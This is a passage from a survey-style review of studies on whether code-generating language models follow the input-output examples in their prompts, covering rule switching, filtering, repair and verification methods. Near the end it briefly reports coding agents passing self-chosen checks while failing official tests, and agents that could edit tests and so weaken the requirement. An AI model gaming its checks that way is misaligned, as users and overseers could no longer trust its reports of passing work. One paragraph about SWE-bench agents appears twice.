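| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.9 | 21.1 | 84.4 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 65.3 | 31.7 | 68.9 | 43.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 32.5 | 100.0 | 88.6 | 24.2 |
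| Qwen3.6-27B | 92.5 | 66.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95.6 | 70.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.8 |

Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B wrote both rules correctly on every instance when the prompt stated them. When the prompt gave examples instead, they switched rules to match the examples on 60.6% and 65.8% of instances, respectively. On the rest, they got at least one of the two programs wrong, even though the three example outputs fitted only one rule. A lack of programming skill can't explain these failures, because the models could write both programs.

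For the smaller models, the switching rate mixes two problems: failing to write the rule and failing to take it from examples. DeepSeek-6.7B wrote rule B on only 43.3% of the instances even when told it, so it could hardly have switched more often than that, and its 31.7% with examples is not so far below. Qwen3.5-9B has more than twice DeepSeek's switching rate, but its rate of writing rule B dropped much more, from 88.6% when told the rule in words to 32.5% with examples. Qwen3.5-9B was arguably the worst of the five at following examples of a rule it could write.

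The ranking is also less precise than it looks. Repeating the experiment barely changed the rates (Qwen3.8-27B switched on 65.8%, 66.7% and 65.0%), but all the runs used the same 20 descriptions, and six instances that share a description and a pair of rules are far from independent. Allowing for this, Liang and colleagues estimate that Qwen3.8-27B leads Qwen3.6-27B by 5.3 points (95% interval −5.6 to 17.5). Qwen3.6-27B's lead over Qwen3.5-9B is clear, at 36.4 points (95% interval 21.9 to 51.4), but this doesn't show that size caused the gap, because the models also differ in training and architecture.

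### Why rule A did better

All five models followed rule A more often than rule B, by at least 25 points when the prompt gave examples. Both sets of examples use the same inputs and rule out the other rule equally well. A model that chose its program based on the outputs should therefore have followed both rules about equally often, as the two larger Qwen models did when the prompt stated the rules.

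The most likely explanation is that rule A was usually the models' default reading. If so, they would mostly have written A without seeing examples of it, and the scores for B are the better measure of whether they followed the example outputs.

Qwen3.8-27B's results fit this well. In the first run, it followed A on 115 instances, B on 84, and both on 79, so it followed at least one rule on all 120 instances (115 + 84 − 79). The same was true in the other two runs. A model would produce this pattern if it sometimes wrote the same program regardless of the outputs. In the first run, Qwen3.8-27B missed B on 36 instances and A on five, and B may have been the default in those five.

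A model's default reading of an ambiguous task can be very stable. Richter and Papadakis found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 44.0% of the tasks in the deliberately ambiguous version of MBPP+ in one attempt, and only 52.1% when it needed just one success in 25 attempts. On most of the tasks it got wrong, none of the 25 attempts followed the intended reading. An example therefore often has to lead a model to a program that it would almost never write without the example.

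### Programs that contradict all three examples

The scores come from unseen inputs, so they do not directly give the example consistency of the programs. For Qwen2.5-7B, it is possible to work out a good part of it. When the prompt contained examples of rule B, 65.0% of this model's programs followed rule A on every unseen input. Such a program P almost certainly follows rule A on the shown inputs too. For each shown input x, the expected output was B(x), and the researchers had chosen inputs on which the rules disagree, so

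P(x) = A(x) ≠ B(x).

The program gets all three examples wrong, so its example consistency is 0. To match the examples and still use rule A, a program would have to treat the three shown inputs as special cases and apply rule A to everything else, which would be very odd.

This is more direct evidence of contradiction than the benchmark scores. In roughly two out of three programs, Qwen2.5-7B wrote code that disagreed with every output in its prompt, yet it wrote rule B on 65.0% of the instances when prompted with a plain sentence. Replacing all three outputs with those of rule A raised the share of rule-A programs only from 65.0% to 73.9%, so the outputs had only a small influence on the model.

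The same results limit how often the model can have followed its examples too closely. Given examples of B, it followed B on 21.1% of the instances, A on 65.0%, and neither rule on the remaining 13.9%. That 13.9% includes any ordinary input matching, as well as crashes and plain mistakes.

These results don't show that Qwen2.5-7B contradicts two-thirds of the examples people give it, because Liang and colleagues looked for descriptions that leave a choice open and asked for the less common choice half the time. GPT-4 failed its example far less often on CodeMind's ordinary benchmark tasks.

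### Choosing a rule and inferring one

A model that can write rule B might still fail to infer it from examples, but the inference here is easy. The description leaves two obvious candidates, and comparing one output with both is enough to choose between them. For these tasks, this greatly weakens the claim that models cannot work out the rule, and it most strengthens the claim that they keep to a usual reading of the description.

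A weaker version of the inference explanation is still possible. Liang and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode, so the models had to start writing code without first working through the examples. Comparing an output with two candidate rules takes only a few steps, but a model that writes the program straight away may skip them and follow the default reading, the one the words most readily suggest. In that case, the two explanations describe the same program. A stricter control could state both rules in words and ask the model which one the examples fit. If the model answered correctly and then wrote the other program, it would clearly be failing to apply what it had inferred.

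*When Specifications Conflict* (2026) tests which part of a request models follow when the parts disagree, and it provides some evidence that the difficulty of recovering a rule from examples matters. Models followed the examples more often when the rule was easy to recover, especially when the examples conflicted with a description in ordinary language. More capable versions of a model also followed the examples more often. However, the kinds of specification compared differ in length and detail, which may explain some of the preference.

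### Inputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs

CodeMind's gains from a single test left open whether the expected output helped or only the format. An earlier experiment suggests that the format matters. Gupta, Bhatt and Jana (2025), in *CodeSCM*, deleted the examples from prompts and, separately, reworded them by replacing each "equals" with the equivalent pair of conditions "at least" and "at most". On a version of MBPP+, GPT-4 Turbo's pass@1 fell by 12.3 points without the examples and by 6.3 points with the reworded ones. On HumanEval+, WizardCoder lost 12.2 points in both cases, so the unfamiliar wording hurt it as much as having no examples.

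Liang and colleagues kept the format fixed in their second experiment. Each model attempted ordinary benchmark tasks with four prompts: the description alone, then the description with example inputs only, with inputs and correct outputs, and with inputs and wrong outputs. They removed the inputs shown in the prompts from the scoring tests. The table gives the pass rates in percent, again averaged over three runs.

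| Model and benchmark | Description alone | Inputs only | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MBPP+ | 66.3 | 69.0 | 73.7 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B, MBPP+ | 60.4 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MBPP+ | 66.2 | 68.6 | 76.1 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, MBPP+ | 72.2 | 76.2 | 79.7 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MBPP+ | 70.9 | 74.5 | 79.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, HumanEval+ | 89.6 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 64.3 |
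| Qwen3.8-27B, LiveCodeBench | 53.1 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 43.4 |

On MBPP+, example inputs alone added 2.4 to 4.0 points, and including their correct outputs added another 3.5 to 7.5. The effect of the outputs was positive in every run, and all five intervals exclude zero. Averaged over the models, about three-fifths of the benefit of an example came from its output and the rest from seeing what an input looks like. This is good evidence that models use examples, and it holds even for Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-6.7B, which hardly ever switched rules.

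On HumanEval+, only Qwen3.8-27B clearly benefited from seeing the outputs, scoring 3.2 points higher than with inputs alone. On LiveCodeBench, no model clearly did. The estimates ranged from −2.3 to +1.5 points, and the effect for Qwen3.8-27B was +5.1 in one run and −2.9 in another. Contest problems usually have long, exact statements, so examples may add little, and many of the failures probably come from not finding an algorithm. In an earlier single run on LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 26 of 175 problems with the right tests in the prompt and 27 with tests copied from a different problem.

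Compared with the description alone, the wrong outputs lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score by about 25 points on HumanEval+ and 23 on MBPP+. On MBPP+, they lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by only 2.4 points and did not lower DeepSeek-6.7B's. The two models that switched rules most often were also the ones that wrong outputs harmed most, as one would expect if they pay more attention to outputs in general. Liang and colleagues point out that this association doesn't prove that one causes the other.

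These losses give some support to the view that models follow examples too closely, but less than their size suggests. As in CodeMind's false-test experiment, the failed programs may have reproduced the wrong outputs or crashed. Qwen3.8-27B still solved 64.3% of the HumanEval+ tasks with wrong outputs in the prompt, which generally meant going against the examples. It also isn't obvious what a model should do when every output in the prompt is wrong, since that is much less likely to be an accident than a single error like the one in HumanEval's median task.

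### A case where correct examples did harm

Correct examples can also make a program worse. *FindStatBench* (Dan, 2026) tested models on mathematical functions of objects such as permutations and graphs. On 199 of the tasks, Qwen3-235B's accuracy over all hidden inputs fell from 63.1% with no examples to 49.1% with five. Accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.2% for functions that return a number, but fell from 70.8% to 43.5% for functions that return another object.

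Three classical functions account for that entire fall. For each one, the program the model wrote without examples passed every hidden input and all five public examples, while the program it wrote with those five examples in the prompt failed all five. Dan's explanation is that the examples led the model to try to infer a rule, when it could have written the standard solution from the description alone.

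The one program that Dan prints suggests a more ordinary explanation, that the model had the right rule but made a programming error. The function takes a list of whole numbers in decreasing order and counts how many are greater than 0, how many are greater than 1, and so on, so [3, 1] gives [2, 1, 1]. The program written with examples attempts this count, but it deletes trailing zeros from its list of results before the counting starts. Because the list begins as all zeros, this step empties it, and the program crashes on any input that isn't empty. That fits its score of 0.06%, or one correct output out of 1,739. The examples may well have prompted the extra step, but the program's failure on them doesn't show whether the model had worked out what they meant.

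The overall drop is also less alarming than it looks, because Dan's measure counts hidden inputs rather than tasks. One of the three functions has 61,219 hidden inputs, so a single bad program can change the total a lot.

### Tests that catch errors

If examples carry information, better examples might produce better programs. Liang and colleagues tested this with 180 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each task, they put together sets of three tests that were either good or poor at catching faulty programs, and kept the sets about equally long. On a separate collection of faulty programs, the good sets caught 92.3% and the poor sets 62.0%.

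Using the good sets instead of the poor ones hardly affected the programs the models wrote, changing the pass rates by +1.1, −0.6, +0.6, −0.6 and 0.0 points for the five models. DeepSeek-6.7B solved 119 of the 180 tasks with each kind of set. With the good sets, it solved seven tasks it had failed with the poor ones and failed seven it had solved. The intervals for these changes all include zero, but their upper ends range from 1.7 to 5.0 points, so a modest benefit remains possible.

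Tests still helped. The good test sets raised Qwen3.8-27B's pass rate by 6.7 points over the description alone, and Qwen2.5-7B's by 6.1.

A test that is useful for checking a finished program may do little to specify what a model should write. Of the 1,236 faulty programs in the collection, 1,232 were correct solutions that the researchers had altered slightly, and only four were mistakes that a model had made. A test can reliably catch a misplaced plus sign and still have the same expected output under both readings of an ambiguous description.

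Random sets of tests were also nearly as effective as the good sets for checking programs, catching 91.3% of the faulty ones.

### Evidence from larger models

The switching experiment covers five open-weight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and none of them could reason at length or run code. Its 20 descriptions are short and were written by hand for the experiment. Much larger commercial models might behave differently.

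Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *DatalogBench* that examples still help such models. They asked six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, for programs in Datalog, a language for logical rules about tables of facts. Including one example in the prompt raised the share of fully correct programs by about six percentage points, scored on inputs that were not in the prompt. Because they compared a whole example with none, the result can't separate the effect of the example's output from the effect of its format. Most failures were programs that the Datalog compiler rejected, and an example may have helped with some of those without clarifying what the program should do.

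*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) comes closest to repeating the switching experiment on frontier models. Mitsui took 40 short tasks, each with a description that leaves one point open, and wrote a reference program for each of the two ways to settle it. One task is to compute a sphere's volume from its radius. Given a radius of −2, a program could raise an error or apply the formula and return −33.51.

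Mitsui first had Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 write programs without any guidance to find their default readings, which differed from the reading Mitsui wanted on 10 tasks for Claude and 11 for GPT. These tasks test whether a model will follow an example that conflicts with its default, as when a model that prefers rule A is given examples of rule B. For each one, Mitsui put one example of the wanted reading before the description and had the model write five programs. All 105 programs reproduced the example, and so did another 105 written with eleven unrelated rules added to the prompt.

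A program could reproduce the shown example just by checking for that input, so Mitsui also scored the programs on a different input where the default would have given the wrong answer. Nine of Claude's tasks and ten of GPT's had such an input, and all 95 programs handled it correctly. Programs written from a sentence stating the same rule did equally well, so Mitsui did not find the gap between words and examples that Liang and colleagues found in every model they tested.

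That is a much better result than Qwen3.8-27B's 70.3% on rule B, but Mitsui's prompts made the task easier. They named the open point in words, such as how to treat a negative radius, and stated what the result "must be". The model did not have to notice that the description was ambiguous or work out which feature of the example mattered. In tasks like the sphere, an expected output of "raises ValueError" practically states the rule. Each model had only about ten usable tasks, so the perfect scores do not rule out occasional failures. The scores are still evidence against the idea that a strong model's default reading is hard to override once the prompt points to the choice.

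Written instructions also failed at times in this experiment. One general instruction required programs to raise an exception on invalid input. For a function that compares the patterns of two lists, Claude Sonnet 5 did not treat lists of different lengths as invalid, and all five of its programs gave the wrong result on the scored input. When the prompt instead contained an example of two lists of unequal length, different from the scored pair, all five programs were right. A more specific sentence about unequal lengths also worked.

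In both experiments, the researchers deliberately chose examples that distinguish between two readings, which everyday examples often fail to do. Mitsui had three models write 600 sets of tests from the ambiguous descriptions, and 42.7% of the sets contained no test that could distinguish between the two reference programs. For example, a sphere with a radius of 3.5 has the same volume under either reading, so a model can reproduce that example perfectly without learning anything about negative numbers.

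## Whether reasoning or running the examples removes the failures

The models in the rule-switching experiment could neither reason before answering nor run code. In ordinary use, running the program on a shown example is enough to catch a contradiction between the two, but this leads to a fix only if the model can write a program that matches the example.

### Discarding programs that fail the examples

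The simplest remedy needs no reasoning from the model at all:

1. Sample many programs for the same request.
2. Run each program on the example inputs.
3. Discard every program that gets any of the examples wrong.
4. Return one of the programs that remain.

AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, sampled up to a million programs per problem, ran them on the examples in the problem statement, and discarded the roughly 99% that failed (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*). Its models are long obsolete, but the figure shows how rarely a single program from a model of that time matched the examples of a hard problem.

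Suppose a fraction p of a model's programs agree with all the examples. If the samples are independent, the chance that n of them all disagree is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of programs that agree (p) | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
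| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3 got the vowel-encoding request right in two of 20 programs, so p was about 0.1. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 20 samples fits the examples is about 88%. Running the examples to find that program can therefore make a usually wrong model right most of the time, without improving its understanding of the request.

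On the requests at the bottom of the table, about repeated connections and the square pyramid, all 20 programs contradicted the example, so a filter would have had nothing to return. This doesn't prove that p was 0, since with p at 0.1, all 20 samples would still fail 12% of the time. On about 10% of problems, AlphaCode's models also found no program that passed the examples.

Filtering programs by running the examples helps least when the model strongly favors a wrong reading of the task, because it keeps writing the same wrong program. It helps most when the model's programs reflect several different readings. Li and colleagues tried to get more variety by asking for half the programs in Python and half in C++, and by adding random topic labels and difficulty ratings to the prompts.

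A filter also depends on correct examples. *Dr. Boot* reports that in APPS, a collection of contest problems, the first reference solution passes the hidden tests 93.28% of the time. The same solutions did far worse on the examples extracted from the prompts, and no program could have passed some of those examples. A filter that uses such examples rejects correct programs along with wrong ones.

### Why a surviving program can still be wrong

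Say that a share c of the samples is correct on every input, and another share w fits the examples but fails elsewhere. A program picked at random from the survivors is correct with probability

c / (c + w).

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. If c is 0.2% and w is 0.8%, a survivor has a 20% chance of being correct, whether the model wrote a thousand programs or a million. More sampling makes it more likely that at least one program is correct but doesn't identify which one.

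AlphaCode was allowed ten submissions per problem, which reduced this problem. To choose them, the system ran its programs on extra inputs that a second model had written, without expected outputs, and grouped the programs that behaved identically. It then submitted one program from each of the largest groups. Grouping raised the share of validation problems solved from 16.9% to 21.0% with a thousand samples, and from 31.8% to 34.2% with a million. Grouping works when correct programs behave the same way and wrong ones fail in different ways. It would not have helped with the request to remove the first and last occurrence of a character, where every sampled program fitted the examples and made the same mistake.

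Larger sets of tests have the same weakness. Li and colleagues estimate that in earlier contest datasets, 30 to 60% of the programs that passed every test were wrong. They reduced this to 4% in their own dataset by adding tests.

The problem persists in recent models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) evaluated techniques for making generated code cleaner, faster or more secure. One of them repeatedly revised programs in response to a code-quality checker, with the public tests as a gate, but still lowered pass@1 on HumanEval+ by up to 9.94 points compared with a single attempt. None of the techniques measurably changed correctness on recent contest problems, so Kadam attributes much of the loss to HumanEval+, where the strongest models already score near the maximum and may have memorized solutions.

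### Explaining the examples before writing

If p is close to 0, a fix has to change what the model writes. *Fixing Large Language Models' Specification Misunderstanding for Better Code Generation* (Tian, Chen and Zhang, 2023) introduces µFix, which makes the model work through the examples before it writes any code.

One case is a HumanEval task to add up the digits of a number and return the sum in binary. For 1000, the digits add up to 1, so the answer is "1". GPT-3.5 first explained how the example input leads to the output. Its explanation was wrong but still ended in the right answer, because the model could copy the answer from the prompt.

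µFix therefore hides the expected output and has the model work it out again from the explanation alone. If the result differs, the model is told that its explanation is wrong and must write another. Only then does it write a program.

If the program fails the examples, the model summarises what the program does, compares the summary with its explanation, and rewords the explanation before trying again. In the digits case, the summary mentioned digits, binary and a sum but got the relationship between them wrong. The program written from the reworded explanation was correct.

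Tian and colleagues also removed parts of µFix to see which ones mattered. The table shows GPT-3.5's pass@1 in percent. MBPP-ET is a version of MBPP with extra scoring tests. Self-repair is an older method in which the model explains an error message, then fixes its program.

| Method | Runs the examples | HumanEval+ | MBPP-ET | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | No | 66.46 | 58.21 | 16.33 |
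| Self-repair | Yes | 74.39 | 64.07 | 23.00 |
| µFix without the hidden-output check | Yes | 73.78 | 64.78 | 24.33 |
| µFix without running programs | No | 76.83 | 66.32 | 27.67 |
| Full µFix | Yes | 80.49 | 69.10 | 35.67 |

The version that never ran a program did better than self-repair, which ran its programs. GPT-3.5 could evidently use the examples better than it did when it started coding immediately. This supports the idea that some contradictions occur because the model skips comparing the examples with the possible rules, rather than because it is unable to.

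The comparison isn't entirely fair, because µFix uses more model calls than the original prompt. Tian and colleagues compared µFix with 15 other methods, but none of them just samples more programs and filters them. Explaining the examples can also fail, as it did with the pyramid request.

### Repairing a program or starting again

When a program fails an example, the usual approach is to show the model the program and the error and ask for a correction. This nearly always solves more tasks than a single attempt, but so does trying again with no information about the failure. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) separated the effect of the feedback from that of the extra attempts, using three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP+. After a failed first attempt, each model had up to eight retries with one of four prompts. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

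| What the retry prompt contained | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| The original request only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Also the failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Also the failed input, expected output and actual output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Also an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Starting afresh worked best for the two smaller models and about as well as the best method for the largest. Adding the expected and actual outputs to the bare notice made no measurable difference at any model size. Verma's explanation is that the models stuck to the failed program when they could see it. They reproduced a nearly identical program in 33 to 68% of retries when the failed one was visible, compared with 2 to 14% when it wasn't.

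Verma's retries stopped as soon as a program passed the scoring tests, and the error reports came from those same tests. A real user wouldn't have those tests, so the scores measure how well each method searches for a correct program with them, not how often it would return one without them.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, kept the two kinds of test separate and studied only 290 hard cases, each a pairing of a model and a task in which none of eight sampled programs had passed the public tests. The three models had between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Each got four more attempts with each kind of prompt, and a case counted as solved only if a single program passed both the public and the hidden tests.

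- The original request alone solved 26 cases.
- The failed program alone solved eight.
- The failed program with generic filler in place of the test results solved 11.
- The failed program with the actual test results solved 26.

The test results helped here, but only enough to cancel out the harm from showing the failed program. İşcan cautions that filler did better than real results in a small additional sample. Plain resampling also succeeded 26 times, so eight failures in a row don't mean a model can never write the right program. Still, about nine-tenths of the cases stayed unsolved with any of these prompts.

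Larger models seem to make better use of an error report. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) let seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, make up to four repairs. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP, mostly in the first two rounds. Repair became more worthwhile relative to resampling as models became more capable. This fits Verma's finding that seeing a failed program does less harm as first attempts get better.

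Part of the MBPP gain probably came from seeing an example, as in CodeMind, rather than from repair. The first prompt contained only the function signature and description, so the error report may have been the first place the model was shown an expected output.

The models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names but only about 45% of errors where the program ran and returned the wrong output. A program that contradicts a given example produces the second kind of error. The error report shows that the answer is wrong, but the model still has to work out which rule gives the right one.

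### Checking a program against the description

Examples cover only the inputs somebody wrote down. To check anything else without running code, a model has to compare the program with the description, and models have been surprisingly bad at this. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models correct programs from HumanEval and two other benchmarks and asked whether each program met its description, so the right answer was always yes. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval programs for which each model answered yes.

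| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix | Summarise both, then compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.1 | 56.7 | 53.0 | 73.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 78.0 |

GPT-4o rejected nearly half of the correct programs when it only had to give a verdict, and 89% when it also had to explain the verdict and fix any fault. Jin and Chen think that asking for a fix leads the model to assume the program is faulty. The pattern is less regular elsewhere. On MBPP, for example, Claude accepted more correct programs when it had to explain its verdict.

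The last column gives the results of a prompt designed to avoid this, in which the model separately summarises what the description requires and what the program does, then compares the two. GPT-4o and Gemini did much better with this prompt. But the experiment contained no wrong programs, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%. The prompt may have made the models more accurate, or it may only have made them more likely to approve any program.

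Both kinds of mistake matter if the model then acts on its verdict. In an experiment described below, Claude Haiku 4.5 reread and revised its own functions without any tests. It broke three correct ones and repaired none.

### Judging outputs without seeing the code

TRAILS, described in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), has a model judge a program's outputs one at a time. One model reads the description and writes inputs for different situations. The system runs the program on them and records the outputs. A model then sees the description and one input-output pair, but not the program, and judges whether the output is right. The system accepts the program if at least 80% of the pairs are judged right.

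In one test case, Alice and Bob play a coin game with the inputs 2 and 1. Given the faulty program, the model followed the code and agreed that Bob wins. Given only the input and the answer "Bob", it worked from the rules, noticed that Alice moves first, and concluded that Alice should have won. µFix hides the expected output for a similar reason, since a model that can see an answer tends to justify it.

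Tambon and Papadakis measured how well TRAILS separated correct programs from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On LiveCodeBench, Olmo 3.1 scored 0.61 with TRAILS and 0.46 with step-by-step reasoning about the code. Qwen3-Coder scored 0.66 and 0.61. On a harder set of contest programs, the best score with TRAILS was 0.43. They chose the 80% threshold because it worked best in the same experiments, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. TRAILS also used 15 to 20 times as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning on LiveCodeBench.

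TRAILS can miss faults that make a program crash. It discards any input that causes a crash because it can't determine whether the program or the input is at fault. One faulty program worked when its first number was no larger than its second and crashed otherwise. TRAILS evaluated only the inputs that worked, so it accepted the program.

The models in this experiment had no extended reasoning, and the setting assumes the user supplied no examples. When there is an example, the expected output for that input is already known, so no judgement is needed on it.

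### Giving the test writer a checklist

A model can also write its own tests and repair its program until they pass. This helps only if the tests have the right expected outputs. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that the method worked poorly even on basic problems because the models' tests were unreliable.

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, studied what makes such tests useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote functions from short descriptions that left out some of the rules. For instance, the description of a function that limits a number to a range didn't cover what to do if the lower limit is above the upper one. Of 48 programs, 30 had bugs. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests from different prompts, and a script ran the tests and returned any failures for repair.

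| What the test writer received | Buggy programs caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The description | 0 |
| The description, with twice as many tests to write | 3 |
| The description and an instruction to plan the cases first | 2 |
| The description and an instruction to test edge cases and invalid inputs | 18 |
| The description and the full rules as a paragraph | 27 |
| The description and the full rules as a checklist, with one test per rule | 30 |

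After one round of repair, all the programs were correct with the checklist, compared with 60% with the instruction to test edge cases. When the group given that instruction was allowed two rounds, the gap was 38 percentage points for each of Haiku, Sonnet and the larger Opus 4.8.

Most of the benefit came from the content of the rules, since the plain paragraph did almost as well as the checklist. Without the rules, Sonnet had to guess the correct behavior, and three times it wrote a test requiring a function that names spreadsheet columns to reject 0, when the reference program returns an empty string. Tests like this wrongly failed correct programs in 33% of checks on three trickier tasks, while the checklist produced no false alarms on those tasks. A wrong test can also spoil a repair. One test expected "1h 0m 0s" from a function that should format an hour as "1h", and the program was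 changed to match.

This is strong evidence that missing information causes bugs that more thinking and more tests don't remove. It is weaker evidence about ignored information, because the models that wrote the programs never saw the checklist. On eight tasks with fully described algorithms, 45 valid programs contained no bugs.

A model can write a test that doesn't fully check a rule, even when the rule is stated. Sonnet tested the rule that a size must be at least 1 with a size of 0, which missed a bug that appeared only with a size of −1.

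### What reasoning models leave out

Reasoning models already do some of this checking before they answer. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025) sorted the steps in 1,150 reasoning traces into 15 types, from gathering requirements to reflecting on the finished code. Reasoning also makes rules much easier to infer, as the string-replacement puzzles showed. But DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini still failed about a tenth of CodeMind's ClassEval functions when the prompt included a test.

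Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, had 21 people assess the reasoning of six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on 100 practical programming tasks. Incomplete reasoning was the most common type of problem, at 44.5%, and missing edge cases alone made up 32.17%. Completeness correlated only weakly with failure (−0.22 on hard tasks and −0.10 on the others), so many programs evidently passed despite gaps in the reasoning. The models were told to set out their reasoning in numbered steps, which may differ from what they would have written without that instruction.

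Extra reasoning steps sometimes fixed a failed task, but the effect varied by model and didn't grow steadily with the number of steps. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) describes a simpler problem, in which a model reaches its output limit while still reasoning and never writes a program. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, this was uncommon on simple functions but frequent on harder benchmarks.

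Sometimes a model's reasoning addresses a stated requirement but gets it wrong. *Are They All Good?* (2025) includes a case in which the model arrived at a conversion rule that does not produce the result the task requires. Checking the rule against that result would have exposed the mistake.

### Agents that run their own code

In most of these experiments, the model did not control execution. Scripts ran the programs for AlphaCode, full µFix, TRAILS, the repair comparisons and the checklist experiment, and passed on whatever the method required. Jin and Chen's models ran no code, and neither did the version of µFix without execution. A coding agent, by contrast, can decide what to run and when to stop.

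The freedom to choose tests doesn't guarantee a useful check. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) examined agents on SWE-bench. In 81 to 100% of the failed cases, the agent's program passed the agent's own checks but failed the official tests. AlphaCode's filter let through the same kind of wrong program, but here the agent also chose the tests. The commercial agents made a single edit in 54 to 66% of their attempts, whether or not they could run code.

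These are the same kind of programs that passed AlphaCode's filter, except that here the agent also chose the tests. Between 54% and 66% of the commercial agents' attempts consisted of a single edit, whether or not the agent could run code.

A more systematic check seems to help. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes DeskCheck, which makes an agent compare its finished change with each requirement in the problem report. The check led GPT-5.6-Luna to revise 161 of its changes, and 91 of the revised changes solved the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 revised 141, and 76 of those solved the problem. Some of these changes may have been correct before they were revised. But among problems that two standard agents had failed to solve, DeskCheck succeeded significantly more often when the check had led to a revision.

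Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* that when an agent can edit the tests as well as the program, a pass after the agent edits a test can mean either that it corrected the test or that it weakened the requirement.

SWE-bench tasks are problem reports, not short descriptions with a few inputs and outputs, so these results don't show how often an agent's final program contradicts an example in its prompt. Repeating the rule-switching experiment with reasoning turned on and a tool for running code would be a good way to find out. An agent that wrote the usual program for the position of the largest number and ran it on [4, 9, 2, 9] would get 1, where the example gives 3. It would then have to notice the difference and change the general rule rather than add a special case for that list.

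## What the failures show about following instructions

Following an example takes several abilities. A prompt might ask for the position of the largest number in a list and show that [4, 9, 2, 9] returns 3, counting from zero. The model has to treat the example as a requirement, infer that ties go to the last position, rank that rule above the more familiar one of returning the first, and implement it in working code. A benchmark score combines all four, so a wrong program doesn't show which ability failed.

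Following a sentence such as "if there is a tie, return the last position" takes much less inference than following an example, but it requires the other three abilities just as much. If models also break plain instructions that conflict with the code they usually write, then ignoring an example is one case of a wider pattern, whereas if they mostly follow such instructions, the difficulty is specific to examples.

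### Coding rules that go against habit

Programming teams often have rules about how to write a program, such as which libraries to avoid, as well as what it should do. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) tested whether models follow such rules. Each of 12 tasks came with six rules, two of which Tang marked in advance as counterintuitive because they ruled out what a model would probably do by default. For example, one web task required CSS Modules, which keep styling in a separate file, whereas models tend to write styling directly into the page's code. A script searched the finished programs for violations.

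Over 247 runs, the models followed 99.8% of the ordinary rules and 90.5% of the counterintuitive ones. Two styling rules, which the models broke in 81% and 90% of runs, accounted for 36 of the 47 violations. The models broke the other counterintuitive rules no more than about 2% of the time, so they did not generally fall back on habit about one time in ten.

One of the two styling rules was also nearly impossible to follow, because it required CSS Modules, which need a second file, while the same task required the whole program to be in one file. Tang attributes five violations to this conflict, but both rules applied to every run of the task, so none of its violations clearly shows a model defaulting to its usual style despite an instruction. The 90% figure for the other task is better evidence of that.

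Tang then tried eight more prohibitions outside web styling, using only Opus, a Claude model. Opus obeyed seven of them every time but broke the eighth in all nine runs. That rule banned urllib, a Python library for handling web addresses and requests, and required a lower-level tool called a socket instead. Opus used a socket for the requests but called urllib to split up the web address. Even a plain prohibition can require some inference, and a reader could reasonably think this one covered only requests. If Opus read it that way, it misjudged how far the rule extended and wasn't simply following habit.

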